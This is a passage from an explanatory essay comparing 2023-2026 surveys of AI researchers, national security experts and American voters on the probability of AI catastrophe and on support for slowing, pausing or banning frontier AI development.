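If a moderate estimate led to support for slowing down, surveys should find the two together. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This suggests that the wish to slow down has spread well beyond safety campaigners. But the figure combines slowing and stopping, so it does not show how many want a stop, nor does it show that the researchers with higher estimates were the ones in favour. If 60% of a group put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more and 60% wanted to slow down, as few as 20% of the group might hold both views.

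Earlier surveys found researchers more divided. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, although moderate estimates of the risk were already common. According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten AI researchers in another survey said that AI should not be developed as fast as possible, while 29% said that it should. The 2026 result may reflect a real change after that summer's incidents, but the surveys used different questions and samples, so their percentages cannot show how large any change was.

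A survey of more than 100 American national security experts comes closer to a direct test, because it asked both how large the risk is and how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, far short of extinction, and 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance by 2050. If both results concern the same event and the same respondents, at least 21% found the risk too high even though they put it below 5%, which is lower than a moderate estimate.

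Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner describe a "gap between judgment and action" in their foreword to the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). They compare the survey to the decision that the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to proceed. The experts also tended to prefer caution to speed. The institute noted that the anonymous answers showed a strong consensus for mandatory regulation, but that this had not led to many public calls for it, which is the pattern that Leahy and Alfour complained about. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, which closed before the summer's incidents.

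Public concern about AI comes with support for caution, but less clearly with support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Three months earlier, AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules.

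A September poll on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar seems to contradict this. The bill would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported it. The wording probably explains much of the difference. People asked about one bill can only support or oppose it, while people choosing between slowing and stopping have a middle option. Some voters may also want to stop superintelligence but only slow other AI development, and they could consistently give both answers.

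The public finds the race argument less persuasive than the government does. In a poll that Ortutay and Sanders cite, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.
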